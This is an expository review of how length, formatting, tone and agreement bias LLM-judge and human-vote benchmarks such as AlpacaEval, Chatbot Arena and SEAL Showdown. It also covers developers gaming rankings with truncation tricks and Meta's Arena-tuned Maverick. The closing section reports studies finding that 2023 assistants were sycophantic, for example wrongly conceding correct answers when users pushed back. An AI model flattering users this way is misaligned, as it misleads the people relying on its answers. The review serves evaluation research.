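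A separate comparison in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) was less favorable. Across 20 leading models, length-controlled AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the English-language ranking from Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS runs. The comparison also used a stricter measure, which counts only pairs of models that Chatbot Arena separates with confidence. A benchmark gains a point for confidently putting a pair in the same order, loses one for confidently reversing it, and gets nothing if it can't separate them. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 81.2%. MT-Bench scored only 26.1%, although its Spearman correlation was also 0.91, so a high rank correlation can hide considerable uncertainty about individual models. LMSYS was introducing a rival benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, which scored 89.1%. The comparison did not include uncorrected AlpacaEval, so it doesn't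 show whether the length correction helped.

### Simpler corrections and deliberate truncation

Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that users of the benchmark had proposed. A *length-balanced* win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's and its win rate on those where its answer was shorter. A *length-normalised* win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's.

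| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and detailed | Gain from truncating answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column shows how much each method rewards the truncation trick. Cutting GPT-4's answers reduced its raw win rate to 3.7%. The length-balanced rate was 40.8 points higher, because the few remaining long, excellent answers made up half the score. The length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty on φ and 12.2% with it, so a developer could still use the correction to give a deliberately weakened model about three times its raw win rate. Length normalisation was harder to exploit and nearly as good in other respects, though it lacks the symmetry of a proper win rate.

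### Whether the extra words deserve credit

The correction treats length as a mediator whose contribution should be removed. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) object that length usually matters because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which doesn't depend on length and includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure as the entropy of the text.

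One experiment repeated each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times in a row. This added no new content, and the repeated answers won less than half the time against the originals. Asking the model for detailed answers raised its win rate. These results show that the judge does not reward length regardless of content, but it may still miss ordinary padding, which is much harder to spot than an answer repeated word for word.

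The LMSYS comparison included a similar test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Telling it to be "chatty" lengthened its answers from 328 to 361 tokens and raised its win rate by 0.7 points. Telling it to explain things in detail lengthened them to 421 tokens and raised the win rate by 6.7 points. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the gains were 0.5 and 12.8 points. The detailed answers gained far more per extra token than the chatty ones, which supports the view that much of the apparent length effect comes from content.

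However, people do not always want more content. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. The judge chose an answer of more than 500 words, but people preferred a shorter one.

### Length-matched references

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca as an alternative to the regression. To provide baseline answers of different lengths, GPT-4 Turbo answered all 805 instructions five times, once in each length band from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each model's answer with the baseline answer in the same band. Like the length bands of Singhal and colleagues, this method requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect.

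The five sets of references are also a test of the regression, because the same model wrote them all. Hu and colleagues scored each set against the standard baseline, whose answers average 364 words.

| Average length (words) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

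The correction reduced a spread of 50 points to about 10 from 146 to 708 words, but cut the score by nearly half at 913 words. This is likely because almost every answer in the 913-word set was much longer than the baseline's. The tanh function is nearly flat at such differences, so the data show little about what would happen at equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate.

Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people who worked in technology and had experience with language models to compare each answer from three models twice, once with the ordinary baseline and once with a length-matched reference. The models wrote their answers under instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical (the "quality" prompt).

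| Answers | People's win rate, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People's win rate, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, quality | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality | 53.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |
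| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality | 46.6% | 40.6% | 43.2% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns of figures, which differ by 13.6 points on average, and conclude that the length-controlled rate matches human preference poorly. The comparison is unfair because the correction estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long, whereas the people whose preferences appear in the first column saw answers of different lengths and could take length into account.

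The last column is a better standard, and against it the average difference falls to 8.3 points. But the length-controlled rate is too high for all three sets of concise answers and too low for all six sets of longer ones. This would happen if φ included some credit for content, so that removing the length term removed too much. The largest errors are for the concise answers from Llama and Qwen, where the length-controlled rate is more than three times the rate people gave in length-matched comparisons.

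AdapAlpaca's own judge came within 1.2 points of the human votes in all nine cases. This is a strong result, but the judge and the participants compared the same pairs, while the length-controlled rate estimates the result of a comparison that nobody made. The two methods also measure slightly different things. The regression estimates how the tested model would do at the baseline's length, while AdapAlpaca measures how it does when the baseline's answers match its own length. A 900-word reference answer to a simple question is probably padded, and may make another padded answer look better by comparison. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

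They also used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate preference model. DPO raised the ordinary win rate of the largest Tülu 2 model (70 billion parameters) by 8.3 points and its length-matched rate by 7.0. For the smallest model (7 billion), the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. On the log-odds scale, between half and two thirds of the gain remained after matching for length. Length therefore contributed to these improvements but, unlike in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, did not account for most of them.

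### Human votes as the standard

The case for the correction also rests on its better agreement with Chatbot Arena, whose voters tend to prefer longer answers, as the next section shows. A method that removes all credit for length should therefore not match their ranking perfectly. The improved match suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did, or in different cases, but it doesn't establish that length deserves no credit. The voters may also sometimes be wrong to prefer the longer answer, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that the corrected ranking is accurate.

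*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges with tests that have answer keys. It studied Arena-Hard-Auto, the LMSYS benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, as AlpacaEval does. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena scores, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94, and with Chatbot Arena's human votes at 0.65 and 0.68 respectively. With only eight models, these figures are imprecise (a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9), but they suggest that LLM judges and human voters agree partly because both respond to something the answer keys do not measure.

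A larger comparison avoids this problem of having few models that differ in many ways. Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with 152,380 items that have known answers. They used it to measure models built on Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. Each row of the table corresponds to a different dataset used in the first stage of training.

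| First-stage data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in every case and more than doubled in two. Knowledge scores fell slightly each time, the changes in instruction-following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model's safety score improved by much. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would have thought these models were much better in every area. But the tests with answer keys leave out qualities that users care about, such as clear explanation, so part of the judge's preference may have been legitimate.

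### Style and factual errors

Feuer and colleagues attribute the difference largely to style. They had judges score answers overall and for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Averaged over four judges, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999 across models, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. But the same judge supplied both scores, so style was not a separately measured feature in the sense of the first section. A judge that favored an answer for other reasons might also have rated its style highly, which would produce the same correlation.

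Their rewriting experiment is better evidence. They altered the answers of their highest-scoring model and measured how much its Arena-Hard-Auto score fell. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes were not equally large, since one false statement may leave most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, a judge that penalises brevity several times as heavily as an important factual error is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

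Feuer and colleagues did not test AlpacaEval or a length-controlled score, and they caution against applying their findings to every LLM judge. Controlling for length would probably have reduced the penalty for compressed answers, but it would have done little about a judge that overlooks factual errors, because correcting for one unwanted feature does not help the judge detect what it misses.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

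Later results showed that the leaderboard had weaknesses besides length bias. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software company Klu, gives the final official results, from 27 December 2024. The highest length-controlled win rate, 86.5%, belongs to NullModel, which its makers submitted to show that the benchmark could be gamed. Among ordinary entries, a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 76.7%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had topped the July 2024 table with 57.5%. Klu warns against treating changes between the two tables as gains or losses, but the Gemma model is unlikely to have been a better assistant than GPT-4o. Its raw win rate was 77.8%, so controlling for length barely changed its score.

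As of October 2026, the official leaderboard contains no model released after 2024. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but scores from this judge aren't comparable with the published ones. Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate to test training methods on small models. For example, G-Zero, a method from May 2026 tested on models with 8 billion parameters, appears in Wizwand's collection of published results, *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)*. The benchmark's documentation advises against using it to decide whether a model is ready for release. For current models, Klu recommends Arena-Hard-Auto or the human votes on Chatbot Arena.

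## Chatbot Arena and the control for length, formatting and sentiment

The human votes used to judge AlpacaEval also tend to favour longer answers. In August 2024 LMSYS published an adjustment for this, called *style control*, prompted by two puzzling results in the Chatbot Arena ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with much larger models, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested they should. Arena, a company that grew out of LMSYS and was first named LMArena, now runs the site and still uses the method.

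### From votes to points

Chatbot Arena chooses the two models for each comparison at random, according to Chiang and colleagues. This prevents a model from building its record on weak opponents or easy prompts, but it doesn't control for length and formatting, which depend on the model and the prompt. A regression can adjust for these features, but the adjustment doesn't come from an experiment that varied them.

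LMSYS fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to estimate each chatbot's strength, which it reports on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins, so one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. LMSYS gives models the same rank when it cannot confidently tell their strengths apart.

Style control adds four columns to this regression, for the number of tokens, headers, bold phrases and list items in the answers. LMSYS calculates each feature as

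(count in answer A − count in answer B) / (count in answer A + count in answer B)

and then normalises the result. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the size of the answers. A gap of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the formula gives 20/1,020 = 0.02. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it gives 20/60 = 0.33. (AlpacaEval's length term uses the absolute difference and would treat the two pairs alike.)

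The formula works less well for formatting, because an answer may have none. One header against none gives 1/1 = 1, the highest possible value. Ten headers against none also gives 1, so in such pairs the feature records only which answer used headers.

### The size of the length effect

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different features included.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
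|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The post does not define the final normalisation. The usual choice is to divide each feature by its standard deviation across all comparisons. If LMSYS did that, an otherwise equal answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival has a 56% chance of winning instead of 50%. A model whose answers were always that much longer would gain about 43 points. Using one standard deviation more of each of lists, headers and bold text would add only another 13 points in total.

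*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public release of its ranking code, gives plain Bradley–Terry scores for votes published in July 2025. The first and tenth models are 63 points apart, so an advantage of 43 points could move a leading model several places.

The regression has a separate column for each model, so the length coefficient can't simply reflect strong models writing more. But as with AlpacaEval, a model may write more on the questions it answers best. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If that happens often, part of the 43 points is credit for good reasoning.

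Style control also uses a single length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. Two models that write equally long answers therefore lose the same number of points for length, even if one includes useful working and the other repeats itself.

### Why the list coefficient falls

When the regression controls only for formatting, lists appear to be the most valuable kind, with a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length cuts this by 72%, to 0.031, and cuts the coefficients for bold text by 66% and headers by 45%. Adding formatting to a regression that already controls for length lowers the length coefficient only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249.

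The list coefficient fell by 0.080 when length was added to the regression, which gives a rough idea of how closely lists and length go together. In an ordinary linear regression, leaving out a feature changes another feature's coefficient by the missing feature's own coefficient times the amount it rises with each unit of the other feature. Logistic regression approximately follows the same rule. The length coefficient is 0.249, so an answer with one more unit of lists must have been about 0.080/0.249 = 0.32 units longer, other things being equal. When length was left out, the list coefficient included the effect of that extra length.

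Whether 0.111 was a mistake depends on whether length is a confounder or partly a mediator. Length is a confounder if a model uses a list because it has ten options to cover, and partly a mediator if starting a list leads the model to write more. LMSYS's votes are consistent with both explanations.

Other regressions on Arena votes have moved the coefficient further. In a later fit that included emoji and tone, it was 0.020. In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) used eleven features, including paragraphs, numbered lists and code blocks, and found a slightly negative coefficient for bullets. These regressions used different votes, and Liu's also used different measurements, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer who read only one of them could conclude that voters like lists or mildly dislike them, depending on whether it was the first coefficient or Liu's.

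### Changes in the ranking

Style control moved some models a long way. The table gives their overall ranks in August 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
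| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell 12 places and GPT-4o-mini fell five, while the Claude models rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th.

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, although length has a much larger coefficient. The effect on a model's score depends on the coefficient multiplied by how unusual the model's style is, so a model that formats very little can gain a lot from a small coefficient. For the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two controls cancelled each other out.

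In its post, LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but the model's overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third. LMSYS also gives no outside measure of quality to confirm the new order. The adjusted ranking agrees better with the anecdotes about Claude that prompted the work, but this is weak evidence because LMSYS knew those anecdotes before choosing the features.

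### Emoji and tone

By 2025, newer models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone. They counted the emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five categories of tone. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or highly encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" included anger and sarcasm.

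| Feature | With length and formatting included | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length still mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.238. Emoji made almost no difference once tone was in the regression. Adding length and formatting shrank the tone coefficients (by about a third for very positive answers), so enthusiastic answers must have tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

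These coefficients look small next to the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. If one unit meant a complete change of tone, the coefficients would imply that very positive answers beat neutral ones only about 51% of the time. The units may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues do not give the unit, but if they divided each tone feature by its standard deviation, one unit is less than a complete change of tone, and much less for rare tones. The raw percentages also do not control for model or answer length, so they include wins that models that wrote positive answers earned through other strengths.

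In the raw votes, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. But they had told Gemini to ignore the user's messages when judging tone, so requested and unwanted sarcasm got the same label. A single coefficient for both could be close to zero even if voters liked requested sarcasm and disliked unwanted sarcasm.

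An enthusiastic tone also differs from sycophancy, and a simple sycophancy score in Liu's regression had no detectable effect on winning (p = 0.72).

With all the controls in place, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

### Meta's experimental Maverick

The Maverick case is the closest thing to a test of style control on a model that its developer had tuned for the Arena. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and promoted a high Chatbot Arena rank, but the rank belonged to an "experimental chat version" rather than the downloadable model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second without style control and fifth with it.

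LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental model wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena called the model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

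Style control therefore lowered the experimental version by only three places. If the two versions differed only in the four features, their adjusted scores should have been close. Either the tuning had improved the experimental version in other respects, or it had added things that voters liked and the regression did not measure, such as its emoticons and tone. The comparison is loose, because The Decoder does not say whether the 32nd place included style control and notes that score differences between models were often marginal.

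A rule about which models may enter addresses this problem more directly than a regression can. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model shown on the leaderboard before its release is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### A second platform

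Voters on another site also prefer long, formatted answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models using comparisons that users make inside an ordinary chat application. The application occasionally asks a user in mid-conversation to compare the current model's next answer with another model's, with both names hidden. Most conversations are everyday ones, and only 12.4% of prompts involve coding. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, so a small group of enthusiasts can't account for the results.

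When the answer on the left was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, it won 20% of the time. When it was 2,000 tokens longer, it won 67% of the time, with losses and ties making up the rest. Scale AI's regression includes the differences in token count, loading time and Markdown elements such as headers, lists and bold text, as well as whether the user was already talking to the model. Users preferred answers that were longer, more formatted and slower to load. The report gives no coefficients, so the sizes of these effects can't be compared with the Arena's.

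| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost most from the control for length.

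The loading-time result is the hardest to interpret. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but concedes that an unobserved confounder could also be responsible. An obvious candidate is the model's reasoning, since reasoning for longer takes more time and may produce a better answer. A control for loading time could therefore penalise a model for reasoning well. Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh under that control alone, but only to third under all three controls. This is possibly because longer answers also take longer to load, so the estimated effect of loading time includes some of the effect of length when length isn't controlled for.

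Answers from OpenAI's o3 often reached users as plain text because the interface through which Scale AI obtained them did not consistently produce Markdown. Controlling for Markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth. This adjustment is reasonable if the interface rather than the model caused the missing formatting, but the plain text was still harder for users of the application to read.

### Differences between voters

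A length coefficient is an average over voters, some of whom may want brief answers. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, argue that such averages hide most of what matters to individual users. They selected the 115 users, out of 13,383 in Chatbot Arena data from 2023, who had voted at least 25 times. For each user, they ranked up to 20 models, once with Elo ratings and once with a Bradley–Terry model, and compared the results with the ranking from all voters.

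The average Spearman correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for choosing a model.

Each user made too few comparisons to support that conclusion. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average, and each comparison involves two models, so a user who was shown all 20 models saw each about six times. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Even if all 115 users had identical tastes, their personal rankings would differ a great deal by chance.

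The gap between the average correlations, 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, also points to noise, because both come from the same votes. Elo starts every model at the same rating and changes it by a limited amount after each vote. Bradley–Terry fits the votes as closely as it can, so a model that has won all of its few comparisons gets an infinite estimated strength. Gârbacea and colleagues read the lower correlation as a sign that Bradley–Terry captures individual taste better, but the method could equally be more sensitive to chance. Their significance tests check whether the average correlation differs from zero, which doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would be a better test. If the two halves disagreed as much as the user and the crowd did, there would be no evidence of personal taste.

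The team found some evidence of real differences between users. A neural network given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than a prediction based on the average user, and Bradley–Terry strengths with 12% less. But the test covered only 18 users, and the team chose the network's design by its performance on those same users, which makes the gains look larger than they would be for new users.

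"Style" in this study means the style of the user's prompts, so the study does not show whether voters differ in how much they prefer long or formatted answers. Researchers could use style control to test this by estimating separate length coefficients for different groups of voters, such as people who ask about code and people who want stories.

### Whether style should count

LMSYS sees value in style. It describes quality as having more than one dimension and remarks that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Headers help a reader find a step in long instructions, and a friendly tone may be what someone wants from a conversation. On this view, the plain score is the right one for choosing a chat assistant because it measures how often people prefer the answers as they appear.

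Liu is harsher, concluding that among the leading models the Arena has become "a beauty pageant". Using about 98,000 votes, he predicted the winners from the eleven surface features alone. Given a random win and a random loss, his predictor ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When he restricted the analysis to models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the surface features still gave 58.5%, while knowing which model wrote an answer gave only 53%.

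His figures don't support a claim that strong. Two models with equal records can give answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may have more paragraphs because it covers more. The effect is also modest, at 8.5 points above guessing. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in close contests, which suggests that much of the apparent reward for length in his full data came from stronger models writing more. His regression did not include the models' identities, so it could not separate the effect of length from that of model strength.

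A better argument for removing style from the score is that style is easy to change. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in detail rather than concisely nearly tripled its raw win rate on AlpacaEval, and anyone who dislikes long answers can ask for short ones. Knowledge and reasoning are much harder to add by instruction. If a ranking rewards presentation, developers have a reason to work on it, as Meta did. Headers and enthusiasm can then raise a model's score, but they are of little use to someone who needs the model to write code or produce output for another program.

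The style-controlled score suits that second user better, but like AlpacaEval's length correction, it also removes credit for useful detail. The regression can therefore raise a model's rank by restoring points the model rightly lost for leaving such detail out.

### Style control in 2026

The text leaderboard now appears to apply style control by default. LLM Reference, an independent tracker, labels the version of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view" on its *Chatbot Arena* page. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes on web-search answers differently, and it returned the search leaderboard to a plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied those effects. A coefficient estimated from ordinary chat may therefore not hold for other kinds of task.

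Arena has also used the regression to correct for new biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May it added a feature to the regression for each bias. The correction for position is easier to defend than the one for length, because appearing on the left cannot make an answer better.

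In 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to randomised trials of length and formatting. In such a trial, voters would see a randomly chosen version of the same answer, with only the presentation varied. There is no public sign that these trials took place. The April 2025 work on tone still describes its analysis as observational, and the changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, lists no such trial. Arena's 2026 experiment with one-to-one chats randomised which models took part, but not how their answers looked.

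## Agreement with the user in Anthropic's helpfulness data

Unlike length, agreement with the user has to be labelled. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used such labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to test whether human annotators reward agreement.

The Anthropic team had first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. These figures date from 2023, and newer models have since replaced all five assistants.

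Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, which suggested a three-step explanation: annotators favour answers that agree with the user, preference models learn this from their choices, and training then makes the assistants more agreeable. The regression tests the first step, and the team ran experiments to test the other two.

### Labelling 15,000 pairs

The comparisons came from hh-rlhf, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a language model for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document. At each turn they read two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one, deciding for themselves what "helpful" meant. Because the same person made the requests and judged the answers,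 an answer that agreed with the user's opinion also agreed with the annotator's.

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random. They had Claude 2 suggest properties that might matter, then merged those with similar meanings until 24 remained.

| Subject | Features |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Agrees with views the user stated; agrees with views the user implied |
| Accuracy and reasoning | Truthful, logically sound, better supported, rigorous |
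| Content | Informative, relevant, concise, matches the user's writing style |
| Writing | Well written, grammatical, structured, higher reading age |
| Manner | Authoritative, persuasive, polite, friendly, empathetic, optimistic, motivating |
| Appeal | Entertaining, engaging, funny |

GPT-4 read the conversation and both answers and decided, for each feature, which answer had more of it or whether they were about equal. The team recorded +1 if answer A had more, −1 if answer B had more, and 0 for a tie. For example, if A was more truthful than B, equally polite and less concise, the values for those features were +1, 0 and −1.

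This coding records the direction of a difference but not its size. An answer with one fewer minor error than the other gets the same +1 for truthfulness as a correct answer compared with a nonsensical one. A coefficient therefore measures the average effect of the differences GPT-4 noticed, whatever their size.

The labels for agreement are also broad, because both questions ask about the user's preferences, biases and beliefs together. An answer could earn +1 by suggesting a meatless recipe to a vegetarian or by endorsing a conspiracy theory. (To separate such cases, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later graded the validity of users' claims in the same dataset.)

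The list doesn't include token count, the feature with the largest coefficient in LMSYS's regression on Chatbot Arena votes. "Concise", "rigorous" and "informative" probably capture some of the effect of length.

The team checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got qualitatively similar results with labels from Claude 2. They consider occasional errors unimportant in a dataset this large, which is reasonable for random errors but not for systematic ones.

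### A prior that favours small effects

The regression uses the formula from the first section, with a term for each feature and none for the models' identities. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data about which coefficients are plausible. Updating the prior with the 15,000 choices gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient.

Sharma and colleagues gave every coefficient the same prior, a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.01. Its density is proportional to

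exp( −|coefficient| / 0.01 )

so it has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. It treats a feature as equally likely to help or to hurt, but it favours very small effects. Under the prior alone, a coefficient has a 95% chance of lying between −0.03 and 0.03, and a coefficient of 0.03 would raise an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to 50.7%. The team chose the scale by testing which value best predicted comparisons outside the training data.

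The prior shrinks each coefficient towards zero, but by less when there is more data. For a single feature, the reduction is roughly 400 divided by the number of pairs in which the answers differ on that feature. A coefficient that would otherwise be 0.24 shrinks to about 0.19 if the answers differ in 7,500 pairs, and to about zero if they differ in only 1,500.

A feature that rarely varies can therefore look unimportant even if it matters a lot when it does vary. This could affect the estimate for explicit agreement, since many requests for help contain no opinion to agree with. But the prior also makes it unlikely that a large estimate is due to chance in a few pairs.

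### Small effects and good predictions

Sharma and colleagues converted each coefficient into the chance that an answer is preferred to another when it has more of one feature and the two are equal on all the others. The largest effects raised this chance from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.24. Agreement with the user and authoritativeness were among the strongest predictors. GPT-4's instructions described authoritativeness as confident or forceful writing that may lack nuance.

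On 1,000 comparisons held out from the fit, the regression predicted the crowdworker's choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted it about 72% of the time. The standard error of the regression's accuracy is 1.4 points, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable.

Small effects can produce predictions this good because they add up on the log-odds scale. An answer ahead on five features worth 0.24 each has log-odds of 1.2, or a 77% chance of winning.

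The accuracy shows that the 24 labels contain most of what the large preference model could use to predict choices. It is weaker evidence about any single coefficient. Having GPT-4 judge whether answers are "relevant", "informative" and "well written" is close to having it judge which answer is better, so the regression partly predicts the crowdworkers' choices from the opinions of an LLM judge. It could predict those choices well and still misestimate the separate effects of, for example, agreement and relevance.

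### Explicit and implicit agreement

Sharma and colleagues combined explicit and implicit agreement when reporting their results, which leaves 23 effects. They did this because the estimated coefficients for the two features had a correlation of about −0.3, the strongest of any pair.

The correlation of −0.3 is between the two coefficient estimates, not between the features themselves. Answers that agree with a user's stated views often agree with the implied ones too. When both features favour the same answer and that answer wins, the data cannot show how much each feature contributed. The regression can explain the win with a larger coefficient for explicit agreement and a smaller one for implicit agreement, or the reverse. If both coefficients have the same standard error, the standard error of their sum is about 16% smaller than it would be if the estimates were uncorrelated.

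Adding the coefficients for explicit and implicit agreement is a sensible way to measure agreement as a whole, but it complicates the ranking. If each coefficient were 0.12, the sum would be 0.24, as large as the strongest effects in the study. Politeness, friendliness and empathy probably overlap too, but the ranking lists them separately. If the researchers had combined those three into "warmth", it might have ranked above agreement. Agreement's position near the top therefore depends partly on how finely they divided the other features, but its coefficient is positive either way.

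### Leaving out data and leaving out features

Two further analyses tested how stable the coefficients were. In the first, Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, each time leaving out a random sixth of the pairs. The coefficients stayed much the same across the fits, whereas they would have varied widely if the features had been too correlated to separate.

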